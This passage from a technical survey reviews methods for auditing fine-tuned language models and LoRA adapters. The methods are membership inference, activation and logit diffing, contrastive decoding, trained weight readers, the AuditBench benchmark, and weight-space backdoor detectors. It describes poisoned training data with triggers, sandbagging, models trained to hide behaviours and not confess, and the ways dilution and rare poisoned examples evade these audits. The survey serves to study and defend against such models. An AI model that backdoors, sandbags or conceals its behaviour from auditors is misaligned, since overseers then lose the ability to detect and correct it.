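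Membership inference could identify individual training documents, which SELECT's leaked-data test only suggested was possible. If an auditor had a corpus of 100,000 documents, 10,000 of them from the training data, EZ-MIA would wrongly flag about 900 at a 1% false positive rate. At its detection rates for Llama 2 7B on XSum, it would also correctly flag 1,760 documents for the LoRA fine-tune, so about two thirds of the flagged documents would be training documents. For the full fine-tune, it would correctly flag 9,900 of the 10,000. To set the threshold, the auditor needs similar documents that were certainly not in the training data.

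Rare documents are much harder to find in a large pool. If a pool of a million documents included the 80 poisoned examples, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about a thousand documents. It would also flag 78 of the poisoned examples for a full fine-tune, but only three or four for the LoRA adapter. These rates are for typical training texts, and poisoned examples may leave a stronger trace because they all share a pattern.

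### When the poisoned examples are missing from the pool

An attacker who writes the poisoned examples is unlikely to publish them, so an auditor's pool will probably contain none of the 80, and membership inference can't identify documents outside the pool. The auditor could write imitations, which might score highly without being members because fine-tuning also improves predictions on similar unseen text. But a convincing imitation would have to include the trigger, which the auditor doesn't know.

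SELECT would still return as many documents as the auditor asked for, with no sign that any were missing. It labels the corpus with the fine-tuned model, which behaves normally on text without the trigger, so the labels would not expose the backdoor either. The part of the weight update that the selected documents don't account for would include the effect of the poisoned examples, but the auditor could not separate that effect from the rest. Even the true documents would leave a remainder, because Adam rescales the gradients and the weights change during training.

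WARP's shares always add up to 100%, so it would assign the missing 1% to the other sources. An auditor who suspected this kind of poisoning could add a source made of harmful requests with compliant answers, but WARP's average error of 5 to 10 percentage points is far too large for it to distinguish a 1% share from none.

Auditors don't need a pool to estimate proportions from text that the model generates. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, prompted medical chatbots with openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." They counted how many of the generated dialogues had a given property, such as a female patient. The rarest property in their tests made up 5.1% of the data. If a model reproduced its training mix faithfully, 1,000 generated texts would include about ten poisoned ones, perhaps with the trigger.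 This could work only if the developer had trained the model on the prompts as well as the responses, because the trigger is in the prompt.

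## What does comparing the two models' outputs and activations reveal?

An auditor who can run both the base and the fine-tuned model can look for differences in what they compute, instead of working backwards from the weight update to the fine-tuning text. This is called model diffing. Some differences show up even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on baking documents may give the word "cake" a slightly higher probability in the middle of a news story. The auditor doesn't need a pool of candidate documents and doesn't have to know the optimizer, the number of steps or the adapter's random starting values.

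### Averaging the change in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. It runs both models on 10,000 random web texts and records the activations at the middle layer, one vector h for each token position. For each of the first five positions j, it computes

δⱼ = average over all texts of (hⱼ in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ in the base model).

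Averaging the shift in activations across texts cancels the parts that vary from text to text and keeps the part common to all texts. If three texts shift the activation by (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the average shift is (2, 0).

The auditor can interpret δ in three ways:

- The logit lens feeds δ straight into the model's output layer, which turns it into a ranked list of tokens.
- Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man, hello → hello, ?". It replaces the last token's activation with a scaled copy of δ and records which tokens the model predicts next.
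- Steering adds αδ to the activations at every position while the model answers an ordinary request. The constant α is as large as it can be without making the answer incoherent.

Minder and colleagues steered a model that had learned a preference for cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Its reply included the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

They tested ADL on 33 fine-tunes of seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six on a guessing game in which the model hides a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. GPT-5 received the ADL results, could send a few prompts to the base and fine-tuned models, and then described the fine-tune. Another language model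 graded the description from 1 to 5.

| What GPT-5 received | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers from both models | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For the false-fact models, grade 2 requires only identifying roughly the right topic. Grade 4 requires stating about a quarter of the planted facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly, though an "exact" fact may be in different words. ADL therefore usually revealed the subject and sometimes the details, but these grades do not measure how much of the wording it recovered.

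The traces appeared after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and were slightly stronger after full fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues could still read them when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained model from before its chat training. An auditor who lacks the exact model that was fine-tuned may therefore be able to use an earlier version.

The team suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the base model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. It lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two of them, as expected if the traces were overfitting, but the result for the third was unclear.

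### Ranking tokens by the change in their logits

A simpler comparison uses only the models' outputs. A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute the change in each token's logit,

Δᵥ(x) = (logit of v in the fine-tuned model) − (logit of v in the base model),

where v is the token and x is the text so far. With their default settings, the method works as follows:

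1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Rank all tokens by how many lists they appear on.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given token would appear on 0.1% of the lists by chance. For the cat-loving model, "cats" appeared on 11.7% of them. The method can detect tokens that steering might miss because they are still too improbable for the model to write.

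The ranking reflects what a model learned, which may differ from what its data contained. The cat-loving model's training data consisted of numbers, so an auditor who concluded from the list that the data mentioned cats would be wrong. For a model that had learned to hide the word "smile", the list contained related tokens such as "selfies" and "photographs".

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training, and had then been trained further to conceal them. One pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "Chocolate" matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, matched a belief about one feature of that language, but an auditor could not have guessed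 the feature from the token. Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they looked for matches, and tokens such as "math" and "Tech" would mean little to someone without it.

The method finds different things depending on the text used, so an auditor should try several kinds. With multilingual text, it found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and with mathematics problems it found "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

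If a fine-tune covers several subjects, a single ranking mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table M by the product of two smaller ones:

M ≈ WH.

Each row of M holds the largest logit increases at one position. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group contained baking terms and another contained programming terms. A third was almost entirely fragments of capitalised words from the headings of the training documents.

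### Generating text from the difference

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the difference to write whole texts. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, scores each possible next token by

(1 + β) log p_ft − β log p_base,

where p_ft and p_base are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and base models give it. At the default setting of β = 1, this amounts to sampling tokens in proportion to p_ft² / p_base.

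Suppose both models give "weather" a probability of 20%, while "cake" has 5% in the fine-tuned model and 0.1% in the base model. "Weather" then scores 0.2 and "cake" scores 2.5, so "cake" goes from a quarter as likely as "weather" to 12.5 times as likely. A meaningless token that rose from 0.0001% to 0.1% would score 1 and also outscore "weather". To prevent this, the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's top choice.

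The auditor leaves out the chat template (the formatting that marks who is speaking) and generates text from five openings, each either empty or a single word such as "The" or "In". Ten attempts per opening give 50 texts. A language model summarises them, and a grader compares the summary with the planted facts.

Brzozowski and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on the false-fact adapters from the ADL study, which cover five sets of facts in each of four models. It averaged at least 4 out of 5 in 16 of the 20 cases, while ADL averaged 2.42 under the same grading. With a different model writing the summaries, contrastive decoding reached 4 in all 20 cases.

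They also tested how much the comparison with the base model contributes. These are average grades over the five sets of facts, with the ADL averages taken from the main comparison, which used fewer runs:

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, default settings | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| Same probability cut-off, no comparison with the base model | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| Ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model | 2.84 | 3.13 |
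| ADL | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The comparison helps, but ordinary sampling without a chat template did better than ADL on both models. So someone who could only read the fine-tuned model's text would still have learned a fair amount, at least about these narrow fine-tunes.

### What counts as verbatim recovery

Brzozowski and colleagues use "verbatim recovery" to mean recovering specific facts, not reproducing training documents. Grade 4 requires two to four specific facts, such as names, numbers or mechanisms, and grade 5 requires at least five. The grader accepts minor errors and receives only the summary. For a model trained on false reports about a drug approval, the recovered details included the drug's name (Relyvrio), a committee vote of 12–0 and a 37% reduction in patients' decline. All three were in the training data, but the study does not measure whether any generated sentence matched a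 training sentence, as ROUGE scores would.

Summaries can also mix correct details with doubtful ones. One summary with grades of 5, 4 and 5 listed a quarter of a cup each of vanilla extract, vinegar and olive oil among its "verbatim" facts. The list of planted facts gives that amount only for the vanilla.

The wording can be checked more closely for a set of models trained on reasoning problems, because the study prints their training templates. One template said "Do not include any additional text in your response", and the model generated "Do not include any other words in your reply". The short phrase "The final answer is:" was reproduced exactly. These models could generate prompts as well as answers because the training loss counted both.

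How often something appears in the generated texts is an unreliable guide to its share of the data. The language model that wrote the false-fact documents had repeatedly invented an expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez, and contrastive decoding recovered her name for all five subjects:

| Subject | Training documents that name her | Generated texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
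| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that a later rewriting stage added her name to the cake documents and that their count missed those additions. Even without that case, the shares differ by up to a factor of three. An auditor could use the name to tell that the data was synthetic, but not to estimate how many documents contained it.

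### When developers mix narrow data with ordinary data

The false-fact models trained only on documents about their planted facts, which makes them unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues raised this objection and tested it by adding between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text to 40,000 false-fact documents. Even the smallest addition weakened the traces considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B it reduced them to the baseline level. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2. The added text also made training less effective at planting the false facts, especially in Llama.

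When the team mixed ordinary chat data into the harmful-advice training, the traces weakened more than the harmful behaviour did. The models gave misaligned answers only slightly less often. GPT-5 still did better with the weakened traces than with 50 ordinary prompts.

The team found much weaker traces of broader fine-tuning, with no clear traces of chat training in three models and only weak ones in models specialised in biomedical, food or satellite images. They concluded that strong traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning and advised researchers to mix as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning sets for their test models.

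*Diff Mining*, which shares three of its four authors with the ADL study, is partly a response to this problem. On a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on false baking facts, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every level of dilution, up to two parts web text to one part false-fact documents. GPT-5's descriptions also received higher grades with Diff Mining. But the test covered only one small model and one subject, and the comparison used the logit-lens version of ADL, which had done worse than Patchscope in the original study. The added web text also left traces of its own, often pornographic terms.

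Diff Mining's result on the 70-billion-weight model with 52 concealed beliefs is better evidence that the method works beyond narrow fine-tunes. Its result on a version of Llama 70B trained on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, is too. The top tokens in the second test included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which reveal the style of the training data but not its subject. Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is limited and call for tests in more varied settings.

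Brzozowski and colleagues addressed the same concern by training Llama 3.2 1B on four published collections of reasoning problems, first separately and then together. Without worked solutions in the data, contrastive decoding scored 5 on each collection and 4 on the mixture, where it identified all four. With worked solutions, it scored between 3 and 5. ADL scored at most 2 throughout, and from its results the summarising model mistook a collection of causal reasoning problems for training in medical disability certification. These datasets are more realistic than false facts about cakes, but each has a rigid format that makes it easy to recognise. The researchers did not test contrastive decoding on narrow data diluted with web text, and they left naturally occurring text to future work.

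### Access needed and grade of recovery

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it has recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion with DAGER | The weights and a gradient from a small enough batch | Exact text |
| ADL | The weights of both models, to read and alter activations | Subject or behaviour, sometimes specific facts |
| Diff Mining | The logits of both models | Subject, behaviour or style |
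| Contrastive decoding diffing | The probabilities of all tokens under both models | Subject, format, names, numbers and short phrases |
| Ordinary sampling without a chat template | Text from the fine-tuned model | Subject and some specific facts |

An auditor can run the last four methods with just a base model and a finished adapter. An outside auditor may have only an online service that shows the probabilities of a few top tokens, which is not enough for contrastive decoding. If the service always applies its chat template, the auditor also couldn't use the form of sampling in the table.

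None of the last four methods recovers the complete set of tokens in the data, let alone whole documents. Contrastive decoding comes closest to recovering exact text, but an auditor without the training documents can't tell which generated details are real. The auditor could still search a public corpus for names and phrases from the generated texts, then use membership inference to test whether any documents found were in the training data.

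In the running example, the 80 poisoned examples are far more diluted than the narrow data in any of the mixing experiments. A pattern they all share might still leave some trace. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) found that comparing outputs and activations can detect a backdoor only if the backdoor leaves a trace on ordinary text.

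## Can a trained model describe what an adapter was taught?

The comparisons in the last section produce token lists and sample texts, which someone still has to interpret. A weight reader is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's weight update, such as "What topic were you trained on?" Auditors can make a reader's training data themselves. They fine-tune one base model hundreds or thousands of times on data they know, describe what each resulting model learned, and train the reader to give those descriptions. They then use the reader on a fine-tune whose data they don't know.

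An attached reader is a small adapter that the auditor adds to the fine-tuned model so that the combined model describes itself. A separate reader takes the weight update as input, and the fine-tuned model is never run. Either kind works only with the base model it was trained for.

### Attaching a reader to the fine-tuned model

Goel and colleagues call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning, or DIT. Let Mᵢ be the base model M after fine-tuning on dataset i, qᵢ a question about that fine-tune, and yᵢ the correct answer. DIT trains a single LoRA adapter R, the reader, to minimise

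(1/n) Σᵢ L(Mᵢ ⊕ R; qᵢ, yᵢ),

where ⊕ means adding an adapter to a model and L is the ordinary training loss on the answer's tokens. The fine-tuned models stay frozen. In the experiments the question is always the same, so the reader can give each model its own answer only by making use of differences between their weights.

The order in which the auditor adds the two updates makes no difference:

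(M ⊕ ΔW) ⊕ R = (M ⊕ R) ⊕ ΔW.

M ⊕ R can therefore also be seen as a fixed model that receives the weight update ΔW as its input.

For the first test, Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 rank-1 adapters, spending about 0.5 to 2.5 cents on computing for each. Each adapter made the model refer to one topic, such as the NBA, but only when the prompt began with a certain code. Training also kept the model's answers close to the base model's when the code was absent. They then trained the reader on 4,660 of the adapters and tested whether it could name the topics of the other 100. A language model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

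| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model for its topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 20 ordinary questions, without the code | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 20 ordinary questions, with the code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| DIT, without the code | 4.76 | 4.82 |

The reader identified the topic about as well as someone who knew the code. An agent built on GPT-5.1, which could question both the base and fine-tuned models but didn't know the code, did worse than asking the 20 fixed questions. But the reader had to be trained on many adapters. On Qwen3-4B it scored 2.32 after training on 36 adapters, 3.78 after 145 and 4.73 after 1,165, with no clear improvement beyond that.

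In the second test, each adapter was trained on 100 invented news stories that expanded on the same headline without containing it. The reader's reconstructed headlines scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma 3 4B. A simpler method, which gave the fine-tuned model its training prompt and summarised the resulting story, scored 3.65 and 4.11. Much of the information was therefore available without a reader.

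DIT did not transfer from one kind of fine-tune to the other. On Qwen3-4B, the topic reader scored 1.25 on news adapters and the news reader scored 1.22 on topic adapters, where 1 is the lowest grade. The readers also failed to name the codes that triggered the behaviour. Goel and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to small and uniform training sets. They also point out that an attached reader may interfere with the update it should describe, and that the combined model cannot access the original model for comparison.

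### Training on more varied behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended DIT to larger models and more varied fine-tunes. They made 682 test models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful and harmless roles, and sandbagging (deliberately giving wrong answers unless the prompt contains a password). In one category, only 6 to 15% of the training examples showed the behaviour. They trained most of their readers on six or seven of the categories.

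A reader could pick up superficial cues instead of the behaviour itself. To make this harder, Shenoy and colleagues removed explicit mentions of the behaviour from some training answers, added examples with the wrong trigger, and mixed in ordinary chat.

They also added a second training stage to reduce invented descriptions. The reader describes test models held back from the first stage, and a language model grades each description from 1 to 10. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the reader on pairs of descriptions, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In these pairs, the better description must have a grade of at least 7 and lead by at least two points. Other pairs contrast the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

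On new behaviours from the same categories, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion, even without the DPO stage. Without a reader, the share stayed below 10% at every size. A description counts as correct if it identifies the kind of behaviour, so under the grading instructions "I sandbag on math problems" is correct for a model that sandbags only in number theory.

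Shenoy and colleagues also tested their method on models unlike those in the reader's training set. One had 52 hidden behaviours that exploit biases of reward models, as did the 70-billion-weight model in the Diff Mining tests. Its answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of these behaviours with the reader and two without it. The reader produced full statements that an auditor could test, whereas Diff Mining had found only related tokens. None of the statements identified the underlying goal of scoring well with reward models.

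Another nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. A language model condensed the reader's answers into five guesses, and in 57.8% of runs one was right. The reader's answers described compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the cipher names appeared only in user messages, which the models never learned to write. Such a reader will therefore probably reveal more about the responses in a dataset than about the prompts.

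On Qwen3-14B, a reader made of a rank-1 adapter on a single layer kept 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on all layers. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information is already accessible inside the fine-tuned model and that the reader mainly gets the model to put it into words.

### Giving the weights to a separate model

De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAcles*, train language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. A model card from the project, *LoRAcle*, explains how this works for a reader based on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model with 48 layers:

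1. Split the update to each matrix into singular directions and keep the 16 strongest. As in W2T, the method of Han and colleagues, this removes the ambiguity of B and A.
2. From each direction, keep only the side that connects to the activations passed from layer to layer. For the matrices that read these activations, this is the input direction. For those that write to them, it is the output direction. Either way, the result is a vector as long as the model's width.
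3. Give the reader a prompt that contains one placeholder token for each of these vectors.
4. At an early layer, add each vector v to the activation h of its placeholder, scaled to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.
5. Ask a question in words and let the reader generate the answer.

With seven kinds of matrix, the Qwen reader receives 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 vectors. The adapter in the running example would supply 32 × 7 × 16 = 3,584 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 14.7 million numbers. The adapter itself has 40 million parameters. The reader never receives the complete update, because step 2 discards one side of every direction and step 4 removes each direction's strength.

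In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere and colleagues fine-tune each training adapter on 1 to 22 ordinary pretraining documents, then train the reader to answer questions about those documents. This means they don't have to invent a behaviour for each test model. For an adapter trained on advice about asthma, one question is what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer covers triggers, prevention and daily coping techniques. Performance improved smoothly as the training set grew to 100,000 adapters, though they caution that the method may need refinement to scale further. The trained readers can also describe some behaviours from full fine-tunes.

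The model card includes a control on 181 adapters that were new to the reader. The loss per token of the correct answer was 1.80 when the reader received the right adapter's vectors, 2.49 with random vectors, and 2.68 with another adapter's vectors. On average, the right vectors made each token of the correct answer about 2.4 times as probable as another adapter's vectors did. This is good evidence that the reader uses the weights and does more than guess a typical description.

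The details the reader extracts are still unreliable. According to the card, it can attach a fact to the wrong name, and its answers are best treated as summaries of topics and behaviour. De Schamphelaere and colleagues say their readers tend to hallucinate and describe only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested a separate reader that takes a network's raw weights as input, without compression or a base model for comparison. Each row of the weight matrices becomes one input token for a language model with three billion parameters. The researchers trained the reader only on networks with harmless defects, such as neurons that never respond, but it could still tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.93 on a standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture that included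 attacks designed to avoid detection. To catch 94% of the standard backdoors, however, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. The audited networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and they expect raw weights to become impractical as input beyond a few million parameters.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test for auditing methods. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and matching versions of Qwen3 14B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or claiming that a program is a complete solution when it only passes the test cases.

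Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of installing it with two ways of training the model not to confess to it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that describe it. To suppress confessions, they fine-tuned half of the models on answers that don't reveal the behaviour. For the other half they used KTO, a method that also trains the model away from answers that do reveal it.

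In the main experiments, an agent built on a language model questions the audited model, can use one auditing tool, and then writes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess captures the behaviour. *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, a model card from ceselder, the account that publishes the LoRAcles project's models, instead scores a reader's answers directly.

| Method | Audited models | What counts as success | Score |
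|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with chat only | Llama 3.3 70B | Any of 10 guesses | 35.5% |
| Agent with text completion | Llama 3.3 70B | Any of 10 guesses | 58.0% |
| Agent with introspection adapter | Llama 3.3 70B | Any of 10 guesses | 59% |
| LoRAcle for adapters of varying rank | Qwen3 14B | Any of 6 answers | 48.2% |
| The same LoRAcle | Qwen3 14B | Each answer on its own | 13.1% |

Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, six points below their introspection adapter. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, report 58.0% for text completion, in which a second language model writes openings and the audited model continues them without a chat template. This method resembles the ordinary sampling that worked surprisingly well in the last section, and it needs neither the weights nor a reader. It works best on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. On models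 trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that their readers are the state of the art on AuditBench. The model card by ceselder shows how much such scores depend on the grading rules. The same reader scores 48.2% if one success in six answers is enough, and 13.1% if it isn't. The higher figure is also inflated because it comes from the training checkpoint that did best on AuditBench itself. A second evaluation with the same number of directions gave 35.7%. Grading against loosely worded descriptions of the behaviours would have multiplied the scores by 1.3 to 2.5.

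Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that AuditBench's models are narrow fine-tunes, so they may be easier to audit than many real ones.

### When the audited adapter differs from the training examples

An auditor who trains test models can't control how the developer trained the audited one. Rank matters much less for readers than for the span check. Goel and colleagues trained their reader only on rank-1 adapters, and it scored between 4.54 and 4.79 on Qwen3-4B adapters of rank 1 to 64. The score fell to 2.75 on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B but was still 4.58 on full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 4B.

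Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, studied such differences more systematically. Their method, WaXup, enlarges the reader's training set by averaging the weights of two test models,

θ̃ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The merged model tends to show a mixture of both behaviours, and the reader learns to describe both. This produces thousands of new training examples without any additional fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the weights instead did not help.

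One of their benchmarks contains 987 language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. The table shows the average grade, from 1 to 5, that readers based on Gemma 3 1B received for naming the task.

| Rank of the adapters in training | Rank of the audited adapters | Without WaXup | With WaXup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.95 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 16 | 3.87 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 64 | 3.89 | 4.19 |
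| 64 | 1 | 4.53 | 4.78 |
| 64 | 16 | 4.62 | 4.84 |
| 64 | 64 | 4.60 | 4.84 |

The rank of the audited adapter changed the grade by less than 0.1. Training the reader on adapters of rank 64 instead of rank 1 raised the grade by more than 0.5, even when the audited adapters had rank 1. An auditor should probably train the reader on high-rank adapters, whatever rank the developer chose. But the test was lenient, because every task in it also appeared in the reader's training set, with different examples, so the reader only had to recognise tasks it had already learned to name.

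Boëlle and colleagues also tested readers on adapters trained with different numbers of epochs and learning rates. The readers had learned from adapters trained for 1 epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and they were less accurate on adapters trained with other settings. WaXup reduced this drop in accuracy, and reduced it further as the number of test models grew. An auditor who doesn't know the developer's settings would do well to vary the number of epochs and the learning rate across the test models.

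AuditBench is a harder test because its behaviours are new to the reader. Using 520 test models from Shenoy and colleagues, Boëlle and colleagues found that an ordinary reader stopped improving after about 300 steps, by which point it had processed each model about 18 times and largely memorised the set. When merged models made up 75% of the examples, the reader kept improving and ended 4.7 percentage points higher. Based on the paper's figures, this raised the share of correct individual answers from about 15% to about 20%.

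The gain was 7.3 points on models trained with conversations and KTO, but only 0.4 on those trained with documents and KTO. On the document-trained models, an ordinary reader was hardly better than no reader. Boëlle and colleagues expect auditing to remain difficult when the differences in training are bigger, for example when a reader trained on supervised fine-tunes is used to audit a model trained by reinforcement learning.

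### Checking a description

A reader writes a fluent answer whatever weights it receives. It also learns in training what descriptions usually look like, so it can produce a typical one when the weights give it little information. In an example from Goel and colleagues, an adapter was trained on stories about a campaign to remove armed officers from schools, and the reader wrote a headline about a coalition that had successfully lobbied to remove school uniforms. Someone without the training data would have no reason to doubt this headline, because it is as specific and plausible as a correct one.

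Shenoy and colleagues found the same problem with introspection adapters. When they applied one to the base model, which has none of the planted behaviours, many of the behaviours it reported came from the adapter's own training set. They also tested it on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag. Some form of sandbagging was reported in 33.0% of answers for these models, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. Most of the sandbagging reports for the two models described behaviour like that in the adapter's training set, such as answering questions on current events wrongly unless the prompt contains a password, rather than what the models did.

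At those rates, a single claim of sandbagging only doubles the odds that the adapter sandbags. If one adapter in a hundred sandbags, the probability rises from 1% to about 2%. Asking more questions helps less than it seems to, because a reader can repeat the same false claim.

Adding 100 models with harmless roles to the readers' training set reduced the average rate at which they reported AuditBench's misaligned behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the readers less likely to report harm.

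An auditor can first ask the reader the same questions about the base model, harmless test models and unrelated adapters. A description deserves attention only if it appears clearly more often for the audited adapter than for these. With a separate reader, the auditor can also check whether the description is more probable given the audited adapter's vectors than given another adapter's, as in the LoRAcle control. The auditor can also ask yes-or-no questions. A reader trained on them was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a given behaviour, but its errors may be related to those in its open answers.

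The best way to check a description of behaviour is to run the base and fine-tuned models on prompts where the behaviour should appear. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. A sampling tool had the model write user messages, and some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated users from different AI companies and confirmed the favouritism. If the behaviour depends on a trigger, this check can fail even when the description is right.

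Different datasets can teach the same behaviour, so confirming the behaviour does not confirm a claim about the data. Auditors need to look up names and phrases from the description in a public corpus, as they do with those from contrastive decoding. Any that both methods produce are more credible.

In the running example, a reader that reports only the most salient change would probably describe the 7,920 clean examples, and its description could pass all of these checks without mentioning the 80 poisoned ones. To interpret such an omission, the auditor could fine-tune test models on similar data, some with 1% poisoned examples and some with none, and count how often the reader mentions a backdoor. If the reader rarely mentions one even when it is present, then its failure to mention one in the audited adapter is almost no evidence that the adapter has no backdoor.

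## Can auditors find a backdoor or a small share of harmful data?

An auditor who suspects that an adapter contains a backdoor can attempt four tasks, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

1. Flag the adapter as poisoned.
2. Name the behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests.
3. Name the trigger.
4. Recover the poisoned examples.

Researchers report perfect scores for flagging poisoned models and, on small models, for identifying part of the trigger. Those scores depend heavily on how the researchers made the clean and poisoned models.

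### Flagging an adapter from its singular values

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, look for backdoors in an update's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate directions. They expect a backdoor to concentrate the update in a few strong directions, because the model has to learn only a very simple rule. In their example, the model outputs "HACKED" whenever the input contains "cf".

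Their detector takes the updates to the four attention matrices in layer 21 and computes five statistics for each:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the update, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)
- the concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)
- the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each singular value's share of their sum
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the update are far larger than the rest.

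Suppose one update has singular values 6, 1 and 1, and another has 3, 3 and 2. The first has a concentration of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.74, and the second has a concentration of 0.38 and an entropy of 1.08. The first would look more suspicious.

The detector standardises the resulting 20 numbers against adapters known to be clean or poisoned. Logistic regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability of poisoning. An early version, which added the four matrices together first, correctly classified 97 of 100 held-out adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. The revised version separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

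### Flagging an adapter from the size of its updates

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained rank-16 adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as injection attacks, which try to slip instructions past an application. Each poisoned example was an attack with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of it, labelled harmless. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding 25 such examples to 546 clean ones made the backdoor work every time.

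For each adapted matrix, Lelle's detector computes

‖BA‖ / √(number of entries),

which is the typical size of an entry in the update. The score is the standard deviation of this value across the adapter's 196 matrices. On the 1.5B model, all 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones. The next table gives the AUROC (50% is guessing) for this score and for the mean of the same values.

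| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 64.5% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 55.6% | 100% |

No single statistic worked on all three models, and none of the 19 that Lelle tried exceeded 70% on the 7B model. The random seed affected the score on that model more than the number of poisoned examples did. Collecting more clean adapters would not help, because the scores of clean adapters already cover almost the whole range of scores of poisoned adapters.

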